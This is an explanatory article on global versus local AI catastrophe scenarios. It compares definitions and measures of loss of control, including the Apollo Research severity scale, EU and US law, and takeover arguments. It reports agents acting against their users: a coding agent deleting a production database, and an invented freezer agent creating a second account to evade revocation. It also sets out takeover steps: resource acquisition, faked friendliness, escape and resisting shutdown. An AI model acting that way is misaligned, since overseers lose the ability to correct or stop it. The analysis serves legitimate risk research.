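# Global and local catastrophe scenarios from advanced AI

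## The two scenarios and what separates them

Writers on the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often contrast two scenarios. In the global scenario, a highly capable AI system gains control of technological resources worldwide and nobody can overrule it, which could end human civilisation or permanently stunt it. In the local scenario, an AI system built for a narrow job causes serious harm after its operators lose control of it. It could kill hundreds of people or black out a region, but people elsewhere could still act and would send help.

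In an invented example of the local scenario, a water company installs software that sets the chlorine dose for a city of 300,000. A sensor fails and reports too little chlorine, so the software keeps raising the dose. The operators send a stop command, but the software has a rule for restoring the dose after interruptions, so it starts adding chlorine again. Several hundred people are in hospital before an engineer drives to the plant and shuts a valve by hand. Neighbouring towns send tankers of clean water.

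In the global scenario, a company puts a far more capable system to work on making cheaper batteries. The system designs better factories, earns money, rents computing power and takes on contracts to run power grids and ports, all of which helps it make more batteries. After some years it runs most of the world's electricity, chip production and communications. Governments notice that it is using up land and metal that people need. They order it to stop, but they can enforce the order only through equipment that the system operates.

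The battery system does much more harm than the water software. It can also do almost any job, whereas the water software does only one, and it ends up controlling most of what governments would need to stop it, rather than a single plant. These differences can occur separately, though people discussing AI risk tend to assume they always come together.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose systems and superintelligence

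A narrow system works in one or a few domains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives ranking web search results and playing chess as examples. A general-purpose system can carry out many kinds of task, including some its makers did not plan for. Chatbots that write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions are general-purpose systems.

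The difference between narrow and general-purpose AI is a matter of degree. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered Go, chess and shogi, so it is broader than a chess program but still limited to board games. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, but a stricter reader would call it narrow.

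The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The definition describes how well a system performs and leaves open how it might be built. A general-purpose system need not come near this level, since it may handle many kinds of task but do most of them no better than a competent person.

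Most accounts of the global scenario also involve misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users want. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, as Burden and colleagues retell it, a superintelligence is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it blocks anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the goal to one million paperclips doesn't help much, because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and so keeps counting with ever more machinery.

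Misalignment also occurs in very simple systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Unlike the paperclip designers, these researchers had specified the right goal, but the agent learned a different one that produced the same behavior until the coin moved.

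Serious harm doesn't require misalignment, though. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes systems that succeed at something people do not want from systems that fail at something people do want. The paperclip machine is an example of the first kind, and the water software is an example of the second. A broken sensor is enough to make the water software fail.

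### What "local" and "global" measure

Global catastrophic risk is the usual umbrella term for very large disasters, but it has no precise definition. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of extinction risks, uses the term for events that could seriously damage human well-being. An existential catastrophe is worse and rarer. It is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Every existential catastrophe is also a global one, but humanity could recover from many global catastrophes.

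Later authors keep returning to the classification in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The paper describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each would suffer) and its probability. Bostrom combined scope with intensity to make a grid of six boxes and put an example in each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
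| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of coping with it, even if it is enormous. A terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as global and endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, but said the same war could be a local terminal risk for a persecuted ethnic group.

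The grid classifies a catastrophe by how far the harm spreads and how severe it is, regardless of which machine, weapon or germ causes it. According to Bostrom, an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been global and terminal. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would involve the same general kind of weapon and be terminal for the cities it hit, but it would still count as local. The paper treats AI as one cause among many. Under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence", Bostrom imagines a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

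Bostrom revised the grid in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He renamed intensity "severity" and gave it three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. "Local" now meant a geographical region or a distinct group. He also added two rows above "global": trans-generational, for harm that lasts many generations, and pan-generational, for harm to all or almost all future generations. An existential risk had to be both pan-generational and crushing. A grid in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, already had a transgenerational row, according to Torres (2015) in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.

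The new rows affect how AI takeovers are classified. The 2013 grid includes "ephemeral global tyranny" as an example of a risk that is global and crushing but not existential. An AI system that seized control of the world and lost it ten years later would fit that description, because the takeover would be terrible but humanity would still have its future.

*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out a flaw in the longer axis. The personal, local and global rows describe spread in space, while the transgenerational row describes time. The grid therefore has trouble classifying harm that stays in one place and never ends. Genocide, for example, is in the local row, although the people it destroys are also gone for every later generation.

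Other authors use similar terms for different things. Chin's dimension of reach concerns whether harm stays with those directly involved or spills over onto third parties, so AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction count as "internalized" however many people they kill. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes a definition under which loss of control is "general" only when no human can control the system any longer, whatever harm it does, if any.

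### Three questions in one contrast

The familiar contrast between the two scenarios combines differences in how broad the system's abilities are, how much it controls, and how far the harm reaches. The risk researcher Seth Baum wrote in 2018 that narrow AI may outperform people at select tasks, but "it remains under human control" (*In order to prepare for the impact of AI*). Baum contrasted this with artificial general intelligence, which could reason across a wide range of domains and might outsmart humanity and take over.

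The range of tasks a system can do doesn't determine whether people can control it. The water software has only one skill, yet its operators cannot stop it. A general-purpose assistant on an office computer may be able to do thousands of things and still stop as soon as somebody closes the window.

The breadth of an AI system's abilities doesn't determine how far its harm can spread either. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus that uses narrow AI to search for security holes, write convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into installing it) and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It would have no general intelligence and could not improve itself, but it could still spread to machines worldwide. If it got into the control systems for nuclear weapons, it wouldn't need to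 affect many of them to cause a global catastrophe. This is conjecture, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work. But the scenario is coherent, which is enough to show that a narrow system's harm need not be local. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, contains a similar argument about the algorithms that select content on social media, which are already in wide use.

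Sources also disagree about whether permanently losing the power to steer civilisation's future is itself a harm or only a danger that harm will follow. This is a moral disagreement, not just a difference in wording. The model in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) separates the step in which a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough for complete world domination, from the step in which it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. The mere existence of such a system does not count as a catastrophe in the model. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right, even if everybody survives in material comfort.

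According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption. For example, a virus that wrecked the world's power grids would leave nobody in charge of the grids, even though the virus itself would not control anyone.

If we set control aside, breadth and reach give four combinations. The water software, the virus and the paperclip machine illustrate three of them, and another invented case illustrates the fourth.

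| | Local harm | Global harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | Dosing software poisons one city's water | A virus with narrow AI disables hardware worldwide |
| **General-purpose system** | An office assistant deletes a hospital's patient records during a clean-up | A superintelligence turns the Earth into a paperclip factory |

The familiar contrast pairs narrow systems with local harm and general-purpose systems with global harm, which leaves the mixed cases unnamed. The degree of human control also varies within each combination of system and harm. Nobody could recall the virus once it had spread, but Turchin and Denkenberger also list a large robot army that attacks people because of an error in a command, which the machines follow exactly.

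Keeping the questions apart also makes evidence easier to judge. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step toward disaster does not automatically support the whole sequence. For example, high scores across many subjects are evidence of a system's abilities, but whether it can open the valves at a water plant depends on what somebody has connected it to.

### Where the contrast comes from

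No single text seems to have introduced the contrast. Its two halves have different ancestries.

The global scenario grew out of early speculation about superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about losing control to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, and the institute later turned to the dangers. Bostrom's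 book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments together, including the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Some people were sceptical from the start. The astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe", and Burden and colleagues call that scepticism reasonable because the early ideas had no formal framework or observations to support them.

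The local scenario draws more on research into accidents, much of it about power stations and aircraft. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Chin applies to AI, concerns highly complex, tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part quickly reaches the next. Minor failures can then combine in unforeseen ways, even when each part appears to work as intended. Turchin and Denkenberger draw on the same tradition when they say that a catastrophic accident typically needs errors on several levels, from missing regulation and short-sighted managers down to programmers and operators. Their examples are Chernobyl and the crash of an Uber self-driving car whose safety driver was not watching the road. The Uber crash is a clear case of a narrow system causing local harm.

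The lines of thought behind the two scenarios still lead to different research priorities. Chin contrasts the 2016 pathway model, which recommends making superintelligence catastrophe a significant research priority, with an argument for spending first on "peripheral systems and savant software" (roughly, narrow AI). Turchin and Denkenberger found that public debate clustered around mild harms such as unemployment and, at the other extreme, the paperclip machine, with little in between.

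Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objected to repeatedly telling one takeover story. A single detailed story leaves out the alternatives, and critics can fairly reply that each added detail makes it less likely. Sotala preferred to list separate routes that could each lead to catastrophe, because the chance that at least one happens is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. The concept of loss of control has also broadened. Early work treated it as all or nothing, while more recent work, reviewed in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), treats it as a matter of degree.

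## How loss of control and catastrophe are defined and measured

Definitions of loss of control over an AI system differ on who should hold control and how hard it must be for them to regain it. Thresholds for catastrophe differ even more, from $1 billion of damage to the deaths of 800 million people.

### Local and general control

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) distinguishes between local and general loss of control. Local loss of control occurs when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising a system can no longer control it, and general loss of control occurs when no human can.

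Suppose a thief breaks into a bank's trading software and runs it from another country. The bank has lost local control, but general control remains because the thief can still control the software. Scherer, a lawyer, listed security breaches among the causes of lost control, along with flawed programming, the speed at which computers react, and malfunctions such as a corrupted file. Scherer was most interested in flawed programming, because a designer's deliberate choice could cause a loss of control that the designer never intended. If the system can also learn and adapt, people may struggle to regain control.

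Scherer thought a loss of general control was far more dangerous to the public than a loss of local control, although it might do little harm if the system's objectives matched the public's. Scherer doubted that designers could easily ensure such a match, because human values are nearly impossible to define precisely.

In the global scenario, people have lost general control, while in the local scenario the operators have lost local control but somebody else can still step in. The local scenario covers a wide range of cases, since even a system that only an army could stop is still under general control in Scherer's sense.

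The water software from the opening example shows another difficulty. The operators lost control of the program when their stop command failed. The engineer stopped the chlorine by shutting the valve, but the program kept running outside their control. Some definitions treat control of a system and control of its effects as the same thing, which makes it unclear whether she restored control.

### The European and international definitions

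The European Union's main definition describes loss of control as the risk that humans will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It appears in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

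The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control more narrowly. Its 2025 edition applied the term to general-purpose systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced that phrase with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

If people could stop a system only by switching off a continent's data centres for a month, they would have a fairly clear but ruinous path to regaining control. The 2026 edition's new wording plainly counts this as loss of control, while the 2025 edition's wording might not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording, so two expert documents from the same year could classify this system differently.

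The European and international definitions give different results for an incident from 2025. Replit's coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) used the incident to test both definitions in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

The deletion counts as loss of control if we read the Code literally. Its definition joins three abilities with "or", so losing any one of them is enough. People could still shut the agent down, but they could not reliably direct it. The deletion does not count under the 2025 international definition, because regaining control was simple. It does not count under the 2026 wording either, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Whether anyone could restore the data makes no difference.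 A user who permanently loses ten years of records and then closes the agent with one click has suffered irreversible harm but only a brief loss of control.

Stix and colleagues don't think the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, partly because the concrete scenarios they found in writing on AI risk all describe much larger disasters. That is weak evidence about a European regulatory text, because people who write about AI catastrophes naturally choose large disasters as examples. Their better argument is that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, and one deleted database falls far short of that.

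The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control still more broadly, to include any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming". This describes the deletion exactly, but it would also describe a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 international definition because it excludes such trivial cases. The paper bases its plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", since responders can work towards recovery only if it is possible. It also treats the definition as limited to catastrophic and existential risks. However, the wording concerns the cost of regaining control and does not mention harm, and as Scherer pointed out, a system that nobody controls may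 do little damage.

### Whose control, and control of what

Other definitions take the point of view of one particular group. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, chose developers. They build on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's four types of control:

- **Explicit control:** the system follows orders literally.
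- **Implicit control:** it applies common sense to the orders.
- **Intention-based control:** it works out what the person probably wants and does that.
- **Delegated control:** it acts without orders, on its own view of what people would approve.

Literal obedience is unsafe, and full delegation leaves the decisions to the machine, so developers aim for something in between. But the more freedom a system has to interpret a request, the harder its behavior is to predict. Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when implicit or intention-based control fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Their definition would include the database deletion, although their study examines only systems that seek power and resist correction.

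The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The paper *Signals in the Noise* quotes this definition, which the institute pairs with warning levels from 0 to 5. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called loss of control "poorly defined to date".

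| Definition | Who has lost control | Must control be hard to regain? | Does the 2025 deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer, local control | Those legally responsible | Not specified | Only while it was happening |
| Scherer, general control | Every human | Not specified | No |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | No | Yes, read literally |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Everyone | Yes | No |
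| Uuk and colleagues | Developers | No | Yes, read literally |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator | Partly | Unclear |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* raises the more basic objection that most of this literature never defines control itself. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer may control his field well and bring in a fine harvest, but he will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

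The paper lists four requirements for being in control. People need to be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. The parts of the operation must also not work against each other. The water company lacks a working loop because its sensor gives a false reading and its stop command later has no lasting effect.

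This approach also explains why people can disagree about the same incident without either side being wrong. The owner of the deleted database lost control of some data but may have kept full control of the business. Control depends on who has it and at what level, so "we lost control" is incomplete without both. The disadvantage is that the definition is broad enough to cover losses of control from as long as people have had goals, so it does little to help a regulator decide which AI incidents to worry about.

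### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues rank incidents by severity and persistence instead of looking for a single definition of loss of control. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

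The measure of persistence covers the case of the engineer at the water plant. Shutting the valve interrupts the poisoning but leaves the software running, so somebody must then deal with it separately.

The taxonomy has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The database deletion is an example. So is a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without asking when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
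- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not regard Deviation as loss of control at all, and they reserve the term for the Bounded and Strict degrees.

These categories come from a review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. The review selected passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, either as a story or as a closely reasoned argument. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so the review then compared each scenario with the definitions in the Code, the 2025 international report, the Singapore Consensus and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Forty scenarios met at least one of the definitions.

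Finally, Stix and colleagues kept only scenarios with an outcome concrete enough to price, which left 12. These come from eight works, two of which supply three each. For half of the scenarios, they found an existing estimate of the cost of a similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculation.

The costs vary so much that an ordinary scale would squash the smaller ones into a corner. They therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points:

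**score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)**

On this scale, an event that costs $1 scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points. The $550 trillion figure is a rough estimate of the cost of human extinction, based on the average of an older estimate of $600 trillion and the world's total wealth, about $487 trillion.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Dividing the logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.146) by the logarithm of 550 trillion (14.740) and multiplying by 100 gives about 62.

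Applying the formula to the estimates in their appendix gives these scores:

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals billions of dollars by hacking financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| Systems that manage power grids black out parts of the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
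| A US–China clash begins with AI-launched drones | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy, causing decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
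| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Some of these cost estimates are rough guesses, as Stix and colleagues more or less admit. For the lockout, they estimated the cost of Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria striking the entire United States, which gave figures from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The scale hides much of this uncertainty, because a twentyfold difference in cost amounts to only nine points.

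### Problems with the dollar scale

The report gives inconsistent costs for its smallest scenario. A footnote says the plotted costs range from $30 billion, which would score about 71, to $550 trillion, but the appendix lists two cheaper scenarios, at $6.32 billion and $3 billion. Stix and colleagues argue that the term "loss of control" does not apply below the $1.4 billion boundary, because all the concrete scenarios cluster above it. The gap between that boundary and the nearest scenario is wide if the cheapest one costs $30 billion, but only about a factor of two if it costs $3 billion. The $3 billion figure is their cautious reading of the phrase "billions of dollars" in the original story.

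How an event is classified also depends on which threshold is used. The same government exercise set a lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out a region and caused $500 million of damage, the event would be well above the threshold for an attack on infrastructure. Stix and colleagues would still classify it as a Deviation, because they used the highest of the available thresholds.

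Their treatment of persistence is harder to defend. They could not estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same dollar figure for both, and every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal of their graph. They acknowledge that the two measures can differ in principle, but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 cases.

The persistence score may not reflect how long a harm lasts. In the original story, the email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful, and years pass before everyone has noticed. This very persistent harm receives the second-lowest persistence score because Stix and colleagues counted only one year of extra medical costs. A trading program that destroyed $50 billion in a minute and then stopped would score about 73 for persistence, well above the email assistant.

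Uuk and colleagues summarise Bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence. That category would be useful, but their graph contains no such point and could not contain one. Their verbal description also differs from the summary, because it describes Bounded events as difficult to contain. They have no name for the opposite case, a problem that does little damage but that nobody can get rid of.

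How a deadly accident is classified also depends on a figure unrelated to AI, the dollar value assigned to each life. In the pandemic scenario, Stix and colleagues use $50,000, so an accident would have to kill 28,000 people to reach the $1.4 billion boundary through deaths alone. US regulators commonly use values of around $10 million, at which 140 deaths would be enough. An accident that killed several hundred people, a typical local scenario, could therefore be either a Deviation or a Bounded loss of control.

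The upper limit of the Bounded category is nearly 400,000 times its lower limit, so the category includes both a large theft and the deaths of more than two billion people. Most local scenarios and most global ones fall within it, so it does little to separate the two. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide it further.

The most important omission is human disempowerment, which is excluded because it is too uncertain to price. One of the eight works behind the 12 scenarios argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity, but it was included only because its author thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. If AI permanently ruled the world but kept everyone well fed, the economic damage might be zero, and the event would not appear on the graph.

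This is hard to reconcile with the scale's upper boundary, which Stix and colleagues call existential catastrophe and describe as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. A peaceful, permanent takeover fits that description and is the clearest example of the global scenario, but the scale cannot measure it, even though it is the case many people worry about most.

### Thresholds in law and in surveys

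Lawmakers set a threshold for casualties or monetary damage and list the kinds of AI behavior that count. They have mostly avoided scoring systems.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

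Stix and colleagues note that the law also lists loss of control separately, among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report. A loss of control counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims or minimum cost.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Amendments have since brought the act closer to California's law.

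European law has no such figures. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reproduces, requires a significant impact on the EU market and effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". An explanatory passage in the act mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. This definition leaves more to judgement than a billion-dollar threshold does, but it can cover harm to democracy or public health that nobody knows how to value in money.

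A 2022 US federal law also defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation "at the global scale".

Surveys need numbers because people cannot give comparable probabilities for a disaster unless they have the same disaster in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. They used a Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

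| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The two lower levels are negligible and minor. The scale covers ten areas of harm in all, including privacy, human rights and democratic norms.

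The severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues has a gap, which they acknowledge, between "severe" and catastrophic losses. They originally set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some risks already cause larger losses than that in a year. They did not raise the top of the "severe" range to match, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

They also warn that entries at the same level may not be equally bad. For instance, "authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic, but they suggest it may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An AI takeover without deaths could also count as catastrophic for these experts, but Stix and colleagues would have no way to plot it.

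Forecasting tournaments use a much higher threshold for catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (results published in 2023), a catastrophe had to kill about 10% of humanity, or 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note this difference when they compare their probabilities with the tournament's much lower ones. At $50,000 a life, 800 million deaths would cost $40 trillion and score about 92 on Apollo's scale, still within the Bounded range.

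### One accident under each definition

Suppose a US cold-storage company gives an AI agent control of the freezers in 400 warehouses and tells it to cut the electricity bill. The agent runs on one of the largest general-purpose models. It starts switching freezers off when power is expensive. Managers try to revoke its access, but it has already made itself a second account and carries on. After two days the company's network provider cuts the connection and the agent stops. Food and medicine worth $2 billion have spoiled, but nobody has died or been hurt.

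| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Scherer | Local control lost, general control kept |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control on the literal wording, though perhaps not a systemic risk |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Probably not loss of control |
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded loss of control, with a score of 63 |
| California's SB 53 | Meets the test for catastrophic harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Above the money threshold, but the conduct is arguable |
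| Saeri and colleagues | Severe, one level below catastrophic |
| Forecasting tournament | Not a catastrophe |

Whether the accident meets the international definition depends on whether "extremely costly" refers to regaining control or to the damage in the meantime. Regaining control cost almost nothing once somebody thought of cutting the network connection, but the delay cost $2 billion. The phrase more naturally refers to the cost of recovery, so the accident probably falls outside the definition. It might have fallen inside if the company had needed to replace every freezer controller in the country.

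Under the Code, this counts as loss of control because people could not reliably direct the agent and, for two days, could not shut it down. Whether it is also a systemic risk depends on whether the same model could cause similar trouble across Europe. Spoiled food in American warehouses would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The Apollo verdict depends on a fairly small difference in cost. With $1.3 billion of spoiled goods, the accident would score just under 62 and become a Deviation, even though the agent would have behaved the same way. The accident also gets 63 for persistence, and would still get 63 if the managers had stopped the agent within a minute and the goods had spoiled anyway.

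The second account is the relevant one in California. The accident meets both parts of the test because the damage exceeds $1 billion and the agent evaded its user's control. If the agent had misread its instructions but stopped when told, the loss could have been just as large, but the accident would not have met the test because it involved none of the listed conduct. Under New York's 2025 text, a lawyer would have had to decide whether a person who switched off the freezers in the same way would have committed a crime.

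Under Saeri and colleagues' definition, the accident would need to be 50 times more expensive to count as catastrophic. The tournament's definition includes only deaths, so no financial loss would be large enough to qualify.

A minor injury would barely change how the accident is classified, except in California. If a warehouse worker had broken a wrist forcing open a freezer door, the accident would also fit California's separate category of loss of control that causes bodily injury. It would fit that category even if no food had spoiled, in which case Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation.

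## How a highly capable system could gain control of the world's resources

The freezer agent's two days of freedom ended when a network provider cut its connection. In the global scenario nobody can do that, because the system controls the connection too. The usual argument for how a system could get into that position has five steps:

1. An AI system becomes better than people at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and research.
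2. Its goals differ from ours.
3. Control of resources would help it reach those goals, as it would help with almost any goal.
4. Its lead over everyone else becomes decisive.
5. People cannot reverse the result.

Writers rarely explain what happens between one step and the next. Chin complained in 2025 of "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from present systems to catastrophe. The most complete attempts to do so are Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The two later works drop several conditions that Bostrom's account requires.

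### Why resources help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system that designs malaria drugs and one that maximises an insurer's profits would each be more likely to achieve its goal with more computers and money, and less likely if somebody switched it off or changed its goal. Either could therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake or feeling anything about the people in its way.

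Carlsmith uses the idea to distinguish AI from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that has a use for power would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might plan better than they do.

The further ahead a system's goal extends, the stronger its incentive to gain power. A system that cares only about finishing payroll by midnight gains nothing from a power station that takes five years to build, though it still has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes. A system may not act on such incentives if it expects people to catch it, because it then does better by behaving. Its developers might also train out the worst methods, such as directly harming people, without removing every tendency to seek power.

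Carlsmith lists the resources such a system might go after, and also the obstacles.

| Resource | What a system could do with it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Run many copies of itself, run faster, train new systems | Other buyers want the chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Money | Pay for equipment, services and people | The system has to earn or steal it against competition |
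| Computer networks | Steal information and take over equipment that software controls | Cyber defences improve as well |
| Factories and power grids | Make and run whatever the rest of the plan needs | Much of this still depends on human workers |
| Laboratories | Develop better hardware or weapons | Experiments take time, staff and buildings that people notice |
| Weapons | Threaten or kill anyone who resists | Governments are likely to monitor them closely |

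Each of these resources can help a system gain the others. It could use money to rent computers, run more copies of itself on them, and use the copies to earn more money. This cycle could be fast and hard to notice. The system could not expand physical production quickly without being noticed, because a chip factory is much harder to hide behind a shell company than a bank account is. But it might still acquire a great deal openly by selling people things they want, as the battery system did.

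### Bostrom's four stages of takeover

Bostrom's book describes a takeover by a single system. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, divides it into four stages.

In the first phase, pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that relies on them at the start but gradually becomes better at improving itself. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the system does most of that work, and it produces the intelligence explosion that Good imagined. In the third phase, covert preparation, the system makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. The last phase, overt implementation, begins when the system is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might start by killing people to remove opposition.

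Bostrom names six skills that would matter most to a system trying to gain control of the world's resources: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money, and improving its own intelligence. He says a system has a superpower in one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, for example, it would have to outdo every security team on Earth working together. A system need not start with all six superpowers, since one that is good enough at AI research can build the skills it lacks.

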